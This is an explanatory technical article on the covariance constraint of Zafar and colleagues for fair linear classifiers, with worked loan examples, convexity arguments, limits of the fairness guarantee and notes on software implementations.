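# Covariance constraints for fair linear decision rules: how they are enforced and what they guarantee

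## What problem is the covariance constraint meant to solve?

Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical rules to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a programme. A computer fits such a rule to records of past cases, and the result often favours one sex, race or age group over another even where nobody intended it. A covariance constraint limits this during fitting by capping the covariance (a standard measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together) between a person's group and the score the rule gives them. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Fairness Constraints* for rules that score people with a weighted sum.

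### Linear rules and how a computer fits them

Take a bank that looks at three features of each applicant: income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in the current job. A linear decision rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the intercept. With made-up weights, the bank's rule might be

$$f = 0.04 \times \text{income} - 0.10 \times \text{debt} + 0.20 \times \text{years} - 2.$$

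The number $f$ is the score, and the bank lends when it is above zero. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and three years in the job scores 2.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.4, so the bank refuses. The same applicant with half the debt scores 0.1 and gets the loan. The cut-off can always be zero, because a bank that wants a different one can change the intercept instead. Raising the intercept from −2 to −1.5, for example, raises every score by half a point. The bank therefore uses the weights to rank applicants and the intercept to set how far down the ranking it lends. For any number of features, the rule is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$ and intercept $b$.

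The bank learns the weights and intercept from records of past borrowers, each with a label $y$, which is +1 for those who repaid and −1 for those who did not. It wants the weights and intercept that make the fewest mistakes, but the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. In practice, the computer minimises a loss, a smooth function that is small when the score $f$ agrees firmly with the label and grows as the two disagree. In logistic regression, the most common such method, the loss for one borrower is $\log(1 + e^{-yf})$. A borrower who repaid adds 0.05 to the total if the score was 3, 0.64 if it was 0.1, and 0.91 if it was −0.4. Training means finding the weights and intercept with the smallest total. Support vector machines, the other classic linear method, use a different loss.

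### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age group, on which the decision should not depend. Leaving it out of the data can achieve little. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier example, in which the task was to predict from census records whether a person's income was high or low. About 30 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women had high incomes, a difference of 19 percentage points. In a simple classifier's predictions, the difference was 34 points when the classifier had access to sex and 28 points when it did not. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening mainly to the preference of most learning methods for simple patterns. Methods that generalise tend to discard rare patterns, and high-earning women were a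 small minority of the records.

After a sensitive attribute is deleted from the data, other features can still carry information about it. If people of one race live mostly in one district, a rule that uses addresses can make the same decisions as a rule that uses race. Computer scientists call this the red-lining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

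Even when no single feature is as telling as an address, many weak features can together reveal a person's group. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a browsing history, where visits to many websites can together reveal a lot about a person's sex even though each visit reveals almost nothing. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one in each of two equally sized groups, and the group averages differ by only 0.2. Guessing a person's group from that feature is right 54 per cent of the time. Adding up 100 independent features of this kind raises the figure to 84 per cent, and 400 raise it to 98 per cent. A linear score is also a sum of features, so training can rebuild the deleted attribute without anyone intending it, whenever doing so lowers the loss.

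### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and how to measure a gap

The technical literature has taken two concepts from US anti-discrimination law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. The longer journal version of *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) defines them roughly as follows. A decision process has disparate treatment if changing only a person's sensitive attribute changes the decision. It has disparate impact if it gives the favourable decision to a larger share of one group than of another.

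A decision rule can have disparate impact without disparate treatment, or the reverse. Zafar and colleagues show this with hypothetical rules for stopping pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon. One rule stops all three men in the example but only two of the three women, so it has disparate impact, even though it treats men and women with the same features alike. Another rule stops two men and two women, so it has no disparate impact, but it treats people differently by sex because it stops a man and not a woman with the same clothing and location.

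Avoiding disparate impact can conflict with avoiding disparate treatment. A bank could even out its lending immediately by setting a lower cut-off for the group that fares worse, but the decision would then depend on group membership, which is disparate treatment. Zafar and colleagues wanted to avoid both. Their method uses the sensitive attribute while fitting the weights, but the finished rule never takes it as an input.

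To limit disparate impact one has to measure it. Call the share of a group that gets the favourable decision its decision rate. Demographic parity is the requirement that all groups have the same decision rate. For a sensitive attribute $z$ with two values, 0 and 1, the distance from demographic parity is the parity gap, which Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, abbreviate as DDP:

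$$\text{DDP} = P(f > 0 \mid z = 1) - P(f > 0 \mid z = 0).$$

The difference is positive when the rule favours group 1, negative when it favours group 0, and zero under demographic parity. The p%-rule instead uses a ratio, requiring the lower decision rate to be at least $p$ per cent of the higher one. With $p$ = 80 this is the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported when Zafar and colleagues wrote.

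The Adult dataset, a set of census records that most papers in this field use, illustrates both measures. In the version that Zafar and colleagues used, 9,539 of 30,527 men and 1,669 of 14,695 women earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. If a rule gave the favourable decision to exactly these people, the decision rates would be 31.2 per cent for men and 11.4 per cent for women. The parity gap would be 0.20, counting men as group 1, and the ratio would be 36 per cent, far short of the four-fifths rule. To meet the four-fifths rule with the men's rate unchanged, about 3,670 women would need the favourable decision, more than twice as many.

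A disparity can look small when measured by the difference and large when measured by the ratio, or the reverse. Rates of 3 and 1 per cent differ by only 0.02, but their ratio is 33 per cent, which fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 90 and 72 per cent differ by 0.18, but their ratio is 80 per cent, which just passes.

The rule in the Adult example made no mistakes and still had a large gap. Demographic parity generally lowers accuracy, as measured against the labels, whenever the labels differ between groups. Whether that is a reason against it depends on where the labels came from. Zafar and colleagues recommend it for cases such as hiring and lending, where the labels may record the judgement of biased people. They think it can mislead where one can reliably check who was qualified. Even where the labels may be biased, they have to assume that the labels carry some information about the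 truth, since otherwise there would be no point in training on them.

### Why a limit on the parity gap is hard to optimise

A bank that aims for demographic parity could minimise the loss over $w$ and $b$ on the condition that the parity gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05. This problem is hard to solve because the decision is a step function of the score. As the weights change, a person's score changes smoothly, but the decision stays the same until the score crosses zero, and then it flips.

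In an invented example, four men have scores of 4, 6, 7 and 8 before the bank applies a cut-off, and four women have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5. The bank keeps the weights fixed and raises the cut-off step by step, which is the same as lowering the intercept.

| Cut-off | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 |
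| 2 to 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 6 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 6 to 7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 to 8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 or more | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The gap is constant within each row and jumps between rows. Most training methods use the slope to find the small change in the weights that would lower the target fastest, make that change, and repeat. Where the gap is flat, the slope is zero and gives no direction. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) makes the more general point that any limit on a count or a proportion has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A larger sample makes the jumps smaller, but the slope between them is still zero. In the Adult data, one man crossing the cut-off moves the gap by 1/30,527, so a graph of the gap would look smooth despite being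 made of flat steps.

The table also has a local minimum at the setting between 4 and 5, where the gap is 0.50. The gap is larger at the settings on either side, so a search that only compares neighbouring settings would stop there, even though the gap is zero at both ends of the table, where the bank lends to everyone or to no one.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any point on such a graph that is lowest in its own neighbourhood is also lowest overall. A condition on the weights is convex if blending two permitted settings always gives another permitted setting. A limit on the parity gap is not convex. Cut-offs of 0 and 8 both have a gap of zero and so satisfy any limit, but the cut-off halfway between them has a gap of 0.50. The same problem would remain with infinitely many applicants, when the gap varies smoothly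 with the cut-off, because lending to everyone and lending to no one always give a gap of zero and the settings in between usually do not.

When the loss and the conditions are all convex, standard solvers find the best permitted rule wherever the search starts. Suppose a bank limits the gap and its rule's accuracy drops by ten points. If the problem is convex, the bank knows that no rule of that form could have met the condition at a smaller loss. Otherwise, the accuracy may have dropped only because the solver missed a better rule.

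Accuracy raises the same difficulty, since a count of mistakes is also a sum of steps. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018) compare the two problems in *Fairness-aware Classification*. Ordinary training already uses a surrogate loss, a function that is easy to optimise and replaces the yes-or-no decision, and one can try the same with the parity gap. But the gap needs limits from both above and below, so that the rule does not start favouring the other group. If a surrogate makes the gap curve upwards, like a bowl, then the negative of the gap curves downwards, and only one of the two limits is convex. Zhang and colleagues note that the only known methods for the resulting mixed problem are heuristics that find local optima. They avoid this problem by using a different curve for each limit. A simpler solution is to use a straight line, which curves in neither direction. The score of a linear rule is a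 straight-line function of its weights and intercept, so it can replace the decision in both limits at once.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers had tried to train classifiers towards demographic parity before anyone used the score in this way. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, 2010) presented three ways to make a naive Bayes classifier independent of a sensitive attribute. Such a classifier treats each feature as separate evidence about the label. According to Kamishima and colleagues, the most successful method models the features of men and women separately, then adjusts the probabilities of a favourable label for each sex until the parity gap is close to zero. This adjustment is specific to naive Bayes.

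Kamishima and colleagues added a regulariser to logistic regression, a penalty on the loss equal to an estimate of how much information the prediction carries about the sensitive attribute. A single number sets the strength of the penalty, and so how much accuracy the user gives up for independence. Their model has separate weights for each group, so it needs an applicant's sex to score the application. Zafar and colleagues objected to this as disparate treatment.

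Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi first circulated their own proposal in 2015 and presented it at the AISTATS conference in 2017. It keeps one set of weights for everybody, replaces the decision with the score, and limits the covariance between that score and the sensitive attribute, which they call the "decision boundary covariance". This was designed to avoid the yes-or-no step, which is still an obstacle. According to *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026), that step makes exact demographic parity computationally impractical for many applications of neural networks too. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) also replaces the parity gap with the covariance between group and score for the same reason. Zafar and colleagues call their measure a proxy because, as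 they explain in a footnote, a covariance of zero does not imply that the groups have equal decision rates.

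## How is the constraint written into a linear classifier and solved?

Zafar and colleagues train the classifier as usual but require the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the score to stay between $-c$ and $c$, where $c$ is a threshold. For a linear rule, this covariance is a linear combination of the weights, so standard solvers handle the constraint easily.

### From a covariance to a limit on the weights

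Take $N$ people in the training data, where person $i$ has sensitive attribute $z_i$ and features $x_i$. The score covariance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,f(x_i),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_i$. The usual formula for a covariance also subtracts the average score from each $f(x_i)$, but this changes nothing here because the deviations $z_i-\bar z$ add up to zero.

For the same reason, the intercept drops out. In $f(x_i)=w\cdot x_i+b$, the constant $b$ meets the sum of the deviations, which is zero, and what remains is

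$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,w\cdot x_i = a\cdot w, \qquad a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,x_i.$$

The vector $a$ holds each feature's covariance with the sensitive attribute. It depends only on the data, so it can be computed once, before training. Zafar and colleagues write the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the classifier's score as $\frac{1}{N}\sum (z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^T x_i$, where $\theta$ contains both the weights and the intercept. The intercept's entry in $a$ is then zero.

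When the attribute has two values, $a$ has a simple meaning. Let $p$ be the share of people with $z=1$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average features of the two groups. The average $\bar z$ equals $p$, so everyone in group 1 has a deviation of $1-p$ and everyone in group 0 has a deviation of $-p$. Group 1 contributes $p(1-p)\,m_1$ to the average and group 0 contributes $-(1-p)p\,m_0$, which gives

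$$a=p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0).$$

The score covariance is therefore $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores, so a threshold of $c$ limits that difference to at most $c/(p(1-p))$. This limit is $4c$ when the two groups are equally large and about $101c$ when one group makes up only 1 per cent of the data, so the same threshold is about 25 times looser in the second case.

Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers are men, coded as $z=1$, and the bank uses two features, income and years in the current job. On average, men are 2 units higher on income and 1 unit higher on years. Then $a = 0.25 \times (2, 1) = (0.5, 0.25)$. If ordinary training gives both features a weight of 1, the covariance is $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, and men score 3 points higher on average.

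Because the intercept has dropped out, the covariance is the same wherever the bank puts the cut-off. In the earlier table, the four men have an average score of 6.25 and the four women 2.75, so the covariance is $0.25 \times 3.5 = 0.875$ in every row, while the parity gap rises from 0 to 0.75 and falls back to 0.

Zafar and colleagues describe the score as a signed distance from the decision boundary, the set of feature values at which the score is zero. The geometric distance is the score divided by the length of $w$, and this quotient is not a linear function of the weights. Their formulas for linear classifiers use the undivided score. Bellamkonda and Prodduturi (2025), in *Lecture Notes*, defend the use of distance by arguing that a classifier is more certain about people far from the boundary, so they should count for more. Demographic parity, by contrast, counts an applicant who just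 clears the cut-off the same as one who clears it easily.

### The training problem

For logistic regression, the full problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise over } w, b:\quad & \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & a\cdot w\le c \quad\text{and}\quad a\cdot w\ge -c.\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the ordinary logistic loss. The upper limit keeps the rule from favouring group 1 too much, and the lower limit keeps it from favouring group 0 too much.

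Weights with $a\cdot w = c$ form a plane in the space of weights (a straight line if there are two features), and weights with $a\cdot w = -c$ form a second plane parallel to it. The permitted weights are those on or between the two planes. This region is convex, since a weighted average of two points between parallel planes is also between them. It is never empty, because it always contains the point where every weight is zero. As $c$ shrinks, the planes move together, and at $c=0$ they merge into one. Even then, training loses only one independent direction in which to fit the data, so with 100 features it still has 99.

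A linear support vector machine (SVM) takes the same two conditions. It looks for a rule that puts each person on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in absolute value, and it charges for any shortfall:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise over } w, b, \xi:\quad & \|w\|^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad & y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i,\\ & -c\le a\cdot w\le c.\end{aligned}$$

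Here $\xi_i$ is person $i$'s shortfall. A borrower who repaid has a shortfall of 0 if the score is 3, 0.9 if it is 0.1, and 1.4 if it is −0.4. The constant $C$ sets how much shortfalls matter compared with keeping the weights small. The objective is quadratic and all the conditions are linear, so this is a quadratic program, a well-understood type of convex problem.

Zafar and colleagues also give a version for kernel SVMs, whose boundaries can be curved. The score is $f(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j y_j k(x_j,x)+b$, where $k$ measures how similar two people are and training chooses the numbers $\alpha_j$. The score can be nonlinear in a person's features, but it is linear in the $\alpha_j$, so the covariance limits remain linear. Zafar and colleagues add these limits to the dual of the SVM problem, an equivalent formulation in terms of the $\alpha_j$. The dual with these limits is not equivalent to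 the original problem with the same limits, because the true dual of that constrained problem has an extra variable for the fairness limit. The resulting rule therefore need not have the smallest SVM loss among the rules that meet the limit.

### What the constraint does to the weights

In the bank example, with weights $(1, 1)$ and $a=(0.5, 0.25)$, suppose the loss at any weights exceeds its minimum by half their squared distance from $(1, 1)$. A squared loss has this shape, up to a scale factor, when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The permitted weights with the lowest loss are then those closest to $(1, 1)$.

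The shortest path to the permitted region is perpendicular to the nearer plane, in the direction of $-a$. Subtracting $\lambda a$ from the weights gives $(1-0.5\lambda,\ 1-0.25\lambda)$ and lowers the covariance by $\lambda\,(0.5^2+0.25^2)=0.3125\lambda$. To lower the covariance from 0.75 to 0.25, $\lambda$ must be $0.5/0.3125=1.6$, which gives weights of $(0.2, 0.6)$.

| Threshold $c$ | Weight on income | Weight on years | Extra loss | Step $\lambda$ |
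|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The weight on income falls twice as fast as the weight on years because the groups differ twice as much on income. The loss also rises faster as the covariance shrinks. The first third of the reduction in covariance adds 0.1 to the loss, the second third adds 0.3 and the last adds 0.5.

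Below a threshold of 0.125, the weight on income turns negative, so of two applicants with the same time in the job, the one who earns more gets the lower score. The records contain no evidence that higher earners repay less often. The weight is negative because men average higher on both features, and if years in the job keeps a positive weight, income has to offset the advantage this gives men. Whenever one group averages higher on every feature, a covariance of exactly zero requires either a mix of positive and negative weights or weights that are all zero.

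A bank that could not justify a negative weight on income could require every weight to be at least zero, which is also a set of linear conditions. At $c=0$, the only permitted weights would then be $(0,0)$, so everybody would get the same score, and the extra loss would be 1 instead of 0.9.

When features are correlated, the loss rises faster in some directions than in others, and the step is no longer along $a$. For a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$, the step is along $H^{-1}a$. A feature on which the groups do not differ can then gain or lose weight because it is correlated with a feature on which they do. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2026) work out such changes for each coefficient of a linear model that they adjust after training.

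The threshold $c$ has no natural scale because scores have no fixed units. In some of their experiments, Zafar and colleagues therefore first train without the constraint, measure the covariance, and set $c$ to a fraction of it. For the bank, a fraction of one third gives $c=0.25$. Zafar and colleagues linked the threshold to the parity gap and the p%-rule only empirically, so a user who wants a particular value of either has to try several thresholds and measure the decision rates for each.

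### The constraint as a penalty

Instead of limiting the covariance, one can charge for it:

$$\text{minimise over } w, b:\quad L(w,b)+\lambda\,|a\cdot w|,$$

where $L$ is the total loss and $\lambda$ is a price per unit of covariance. Because the problem is convex, every threshold $c$ has a matching price that leads to the same solution. Mathematicians call this price the Lagrange multiplier.

In the bank's case, the penalty coefficients that match the thresholds are the step sizes in the last column of the table. A coefficient of 1.6 gives the weights $(0.2, 0.6)$, just as a threshold of 0.25 does. The coefficient also measures how fast the loss rises as the threshold tightens, so lowering $c$ from 0.25 to 0.24 adds about $1.6\times 0.01=0.016$ to the loss. At any coefficient of 2.4 or more, the covariance is exactly zero and the weights stop changing.

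The threshold is more convenient for someone who has to meet a stated limit, because with a penalty the covariance is known only after training. Penalties fit more easily into software that minimises a single function, and they are still in use. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) adds one to logistic regression that penalises dependence between an estimate of the sensitive attribute and the predicted probabilities. In its simulations with 1,000 people, a larger penalty weight reduced the disparity and raised the error rate, and both varied more from one simulated dataset to the next.

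### Why the score has to be linear

The constraint limits the covariance from above and below, and both limits are convex for every dataset only when the score is linear in the weights. Zafar and colleagues say the covariance is easy to include because it is a convex function of the weights, which they derive from the convexity of the distance to the boundary. But a curved convex function generally makes only one of the two limits convex, as with the parity gap. A curved score would not guarantee even that one, because the covariance formula multiplies one group's scores by a negative number, $-p$, and so mixes upward and downward curves.

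Because the constraint is linear, very high and very low scores count in full. One could limit their effect, for example by replacing the score $f$ with $0.5+f$, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Everyone with a score above 0.5 would then count the same, which is much closer to a yes-or-no decision. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) starts from fairness constraints that use this clipped score. These constraints are not convex, so the paper replaces them with convex surrogates in its experiments.

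One of these surrogates replaces the clipped score with $\log_4(1+e^{f})$. At a score of 0, both functions equal 0.5. At a score of 3, the clipped score is 1 and the surrogate is about 2.2, so the surrogate restores much of the influence of extreme scores that clipping had removed. Zafar and colleagues faced the same obstacle when they extended their method to error rates, where the covariance involves only people the rule misclassifies and is no longer linear.

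### Limiting the loss instead

An employer may be unable to accept the drop in performance that a given threshold brings. US law lets employers defend some disparate impact as a "business necessity". As Zafar and colleagues understand the doctrine, the employer still has to choose the decisions with the least disparate impact that the required performance allows. For this they turn the problem around:

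$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise over } w, b:\quad & |a\cdot w|\\ \text{subject to}\quad & L(w,b)\le(1+\gamma)\,L^*,\end{aligned}$$

where $L^*$ is the smallest loss that training can reach without any fairness condition. A $\gamma$ of 0.2 allows the loss to rise by 20 per cent. This problem is convex too, since the absolute value of a linear function is convex and so is the set of weights whose loss stays under a limit.

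If the bank's smallest loss is 2, a $\gamma$ of 0.2 allows an extra loss of 0.4. The solution is then $(0.2, 0.6)$ with a covariance of 0.25, the same rule as before. With $\gamma=0.05$ the covariance falls only to 0.5, and with $\gamma=0.45$ it reaches zero. The solutions to both programs lie on the same curve, and the programs differ only in which quantity the user fixes in advance.

Setting $\gamma=0$ permits only rules with the smallest training loss, so it can reduce the covariance only when several rules tie for that loss. It usually has no effect. In the bank's case, only one rule has the smallest loss, so the covariance stays at 0.75. Zafar and colleagues write that the setting gives maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy, which is correct only if "accuracy" is read as training loss.

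The reversed program is an imperfect model of the legal test because it minimises the covariance, while the doctrine concerns disparate impact. It also expresses the employer's needs as a percentage of a training loss, whereas a bank would more naturally argue in terms of defaults or profits.

The second version of the program limits the loss of each person separately:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise over } w, b:\quad & |a\cdot w|\\ \text{subject to}\quad & L_i(w,b)\le(1+\gamma_i)\,L_i(w^*,b^*)\quad\text{for every } i,\end{aligned}$$

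where $L_i$ is person $i$'s share of the loss and $(w^*,b^*)$ is the rule from ordinary training. The purpose is to protect chosen people from losing a favourable decision. For a borrower who repaid, $\gamma_i=0$ means that the score cannot fall. If $\gamma_i$ is zero for everyone, the total loss cannot rise either, and when only one rule has the smallest loss, nothing changes. The user has to leave some people unprotected to get any reduction in covariance.

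The same $\gamma_i$ also protects people very unequally. For example, two borrowers who repaid and have scores of 0.1 and 3 have losses of 0.64 and 0.05, respectively. The approval threshold is a score of zero, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. An allowance of 10 per cent could let the score of 0.1 fall to −0.03, below the threshold. The borrower at 3 would stay above zero even if the loss grew fourteenfold.

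In the 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues say that $\gamma_i=0$ keeps a person's estimated probability of a favourable label from falling, but this holds only for people whose label is favourable. For a borrower who defaulted, a lower score means a smaller loss, so the condition stops the score from rising but not from falling. Requiring $f(x_i)\ge 0$ for each person to be protected avoids this problem. This condition is simpler, since it is linear in the weights and does not depend on the label. In their experiments, Zafar and colleagues required the distance from the boundary to stay positive for the people they wanted to protect. They warn that limits on individuals can reduce accuracy more than a limit on the total loss does at the same level of fairness.

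### What the solution is optimal for

Zafar and colleagues point out that the trade-off between loss and covariance is Pareto optimal because the problem is convex. No linear rule on the same features has a smaller training loss than the solution without also having a larger covariance, or the reverse. Each row of the bank's table is a point on this Pareto frontier.

The guarantee covers the loss and the covariance, but neither is what the bank ultimately cares about. A rule with a smaller loss can make more mistakes. Suppose two borrowers both repaid. A rule that scores both at 0.1 approves both and has a loss of 1.29. A rule that scores them at 3 and −0.4 has a loss of 0.96 but wrongly refuses the second borrower.

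The covariance can also be nonzero when the parity gap is zero. In the earlier table, the bank that lends to everyone has equal decision rates for the two groups and a covariance of 0.875. Zafar and colleagues state that when two groups have equal decision rates, the covariance will be close to zero in a large enough sample. That would follow if the score were independent of the attribute, but equal decision rates alone do not imply it.

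The mismatch also occurs with non-trivial rules. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset in which a rule has a parity gap of 0, but the linear surrogate, which compares average signed distances from the boundary, is 0.5. This can happen when a few members of one group score far above the cut-off and raise their group's average without changing its decision rate. A strict threshold excludes such a rule, even if its loss is smaller than that of any rule the constrained program can find. The frontier between accuracy and the parity gap can therefore contain rules that no choice of $c$ will produce. Zhang and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error, in which the surrogate is 0 and the parity gap is 0.25.

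The guarantee also holds only for the training data. The vector $a$ is estimated from a sample, and the groups' average features will differ somewhat among new applicants. The estimate can be poor for a small group. Finally, the guarantee holds only for the convex program, and Zafar and colleagues say they cannot promise Pareto optimality for their constraints on error rates.

### Software

Several free packages implement the method. In Python, scikit-lego's DemographicParityClassifier solves the logistic program with a covariance threshold set by the user (*Linear Models*). By default it leaves the sensitive attribute out of the features, and it adds an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights. The solution is therefore optimal for the loss plus this penalty, and the penalty itself tends to shrink the weights and with them the covariance. The class is still in version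 0.9.8, released in February 2026 (Warmerdam and Brouns, 2026, *scikit-lego*), but the documentation carries a warning that suggests using ThresholdOptimizer, from the fairlearn package, instead. ThresholdOptimizer adjusts the cut-offs of an already trained model separately for each group, so it needs the sensitive attribute when making decisions.

Another Python package, fairpy, contains a class adapted from the code that Zafar and colleagues published. The class lacks the original's "sep_constraint" option, which turns on the person-by-person limits.

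The R package fairml offers the method for logistic and ordinary linear regression. Its functions zlm.orig and zlrm.orig limit the covariance, as in the original paper, while zlm and zlrm limit the correlation between the attribute and the score (Scutari, *Zafar's Linear and Logistic Regressions*). Version 0.9.1 still includes all four functions (Scutari, *fairml*).

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two quantities' standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Halving the weights and the intercept halves the covariance without changing any decision, but leaves the correlation unchanged. A limit on the correlation is not convex, so the source file *R/zlrm.R* solves the covariance program repeatedly, searching for the threshold $c$ at which the correlation matches the user's limit.

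When the limit is zero, the same file drops every feature that has any covariance with the sensitive attribute and fits an ordinary logistic regression to the rest, instead of solving the program with $c=0$. In real data, almost every feature has at least a tiny covariance with the attribute, so little may remain besides the intercept. For the bank, this shortcut would discard both income and years in the job, whereas the program with $c=0$ keeps both, with weights of −0.2 and 0.4. A user of fairml who wants a covariance of practically zero is better off entering a very small positive limit than zero.

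## What does a small covariance say about who gets the favourable decision?

A small score covariance means that the two groups have similar average scores. But the favourable decision goes to everyone who scores above the cut-off, and two groups with the same average can have very different shares of people above it. Decision rates also depend on how each group's scores are spread around its average, which a covariance limit does not control.

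### Score covariance and decision covariance

Recall that the score covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the groups' average scores, with $p$ the share of people in group 1:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,f)=p(1-p)\,\big(E[f\mid z=1]-E[f\mid z=0]\big).$$

The same identity holds for any other number attached to each person. If that number is the decision, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each group's average is its approval rate, so the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the parity gap.

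This second covariance is the parity gap multiplied by a constant, so limiting it would limit the gap exactly. With two equally large groups, keeping it below 0.0125 would keep the gap below 5 percentage points. But the decision covariance is also as hard to optimise as the gap itself. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, tried to limit decision rates directly by giving the solver a yes-or-no variable for each person, and found this too slow for all but very small datasets.

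Sometimes the score is the outcome, as when a lender uses a linear formula to set each customer's credit limit. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines demographic parity for such models as equal average predictions in both groups, which a covariance of zero guarantees. The paper adds that a model can meet this definition and still use features that stand in for the sensitive attribute. For example, in the bank's rule with weights of −0.2 on income and 0.4 on years in the job, income lowers men's average score by 0.4 relative to women's and years in the job raise it by 0.4, so the two effects cancel.

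### The covariance adds up the gaps at all cut-offs

A second identity shows what the average scores have to do with decision rates. The difference between two averages equals the area between the curves that give, for each cut-off $t$, the share of each group above it:

$$E[f\mid z=1]-E[f\mid z=0]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(P(f>t\mid z=1)-P(f>t\mid z=0)\big)\,dt.$$

The expression inside the integral is the parity gap the bank would have with its cut-off at $t$. In the earlier example with four men and four women, the gap was 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 as the cut-off rose from 1 to 8. Each gap held over a range one point wide, so the integral is their sum, 3.5, which is the difference between the men's average of 6.25 and the women's average of 2.75.

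The score covariance is thus $p(1-p)$ times the sum of the gaps at every possible cut-off, but the bank uses only one cut-off. When the covariance is zero, any gaps that favour group 1 at some cut-offs are cancelled by gaps that favour group 0 at others. The same group therefore cannot have the higher decision rate at every cut-off, but zero covariance does not determine how large the gap is at the bank's cut-off or which group it favours.

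Olfat and Aswani also consider every cut-off, because someone who wanted to discriminate could choose a cut-off that favours one group. They define fairness by the largest gap at any cut-off, so a gap at one cut-off cannot offset a gap at another. If the gap is small at every cut-off, knowing whether a person's score lies above a chosen value hardly helps anyone guess the person's group.

### When equal averages do give equal rates

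Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. The decision rates are then $\Phi(\mu_1/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\mu_0/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Zero covariance makes the averages equal, so the two distributions coincide and demographic parity holds at every cut-off.

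A positive threshold gives a limit on the gap. A threshold of $c$ allows the averages to differ by at most $\Delta=c/(p(1-p))$. A bell curve is highest in the middle, so a given difference in averages produces the largest gap when the cut-off lies halfway between them. One group's average is then $\Delta/2$ above the cut-off and the other's is $\Delta/2$ below it, which gives

$$|\text{DDP}|\le \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

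For $c=0.05$ and $\sigma=1$, the limit depends heavily on the size of the smaller group.

| Share of people in the smaller group | Allowed difference in average scores | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 8 points |
| 20% | 0.31 | 12 points |
| 10% | 0.56 | 22 points |
| 5% | 1.05 | 40 points |
| 1% | 5.05 | 99 points |

A threshold that looks strict for men and women could therefore permit almost any treatment of a small ethnic minority. Setting $c$ as a fraction of the unconstrained rule's covariance, as Zafar and colleagues sometimes do, avoids this problem because both covariances contain the factor $p(1-p)$. Halving the covariance then also halves the difference in averages, whatever the group sizes.

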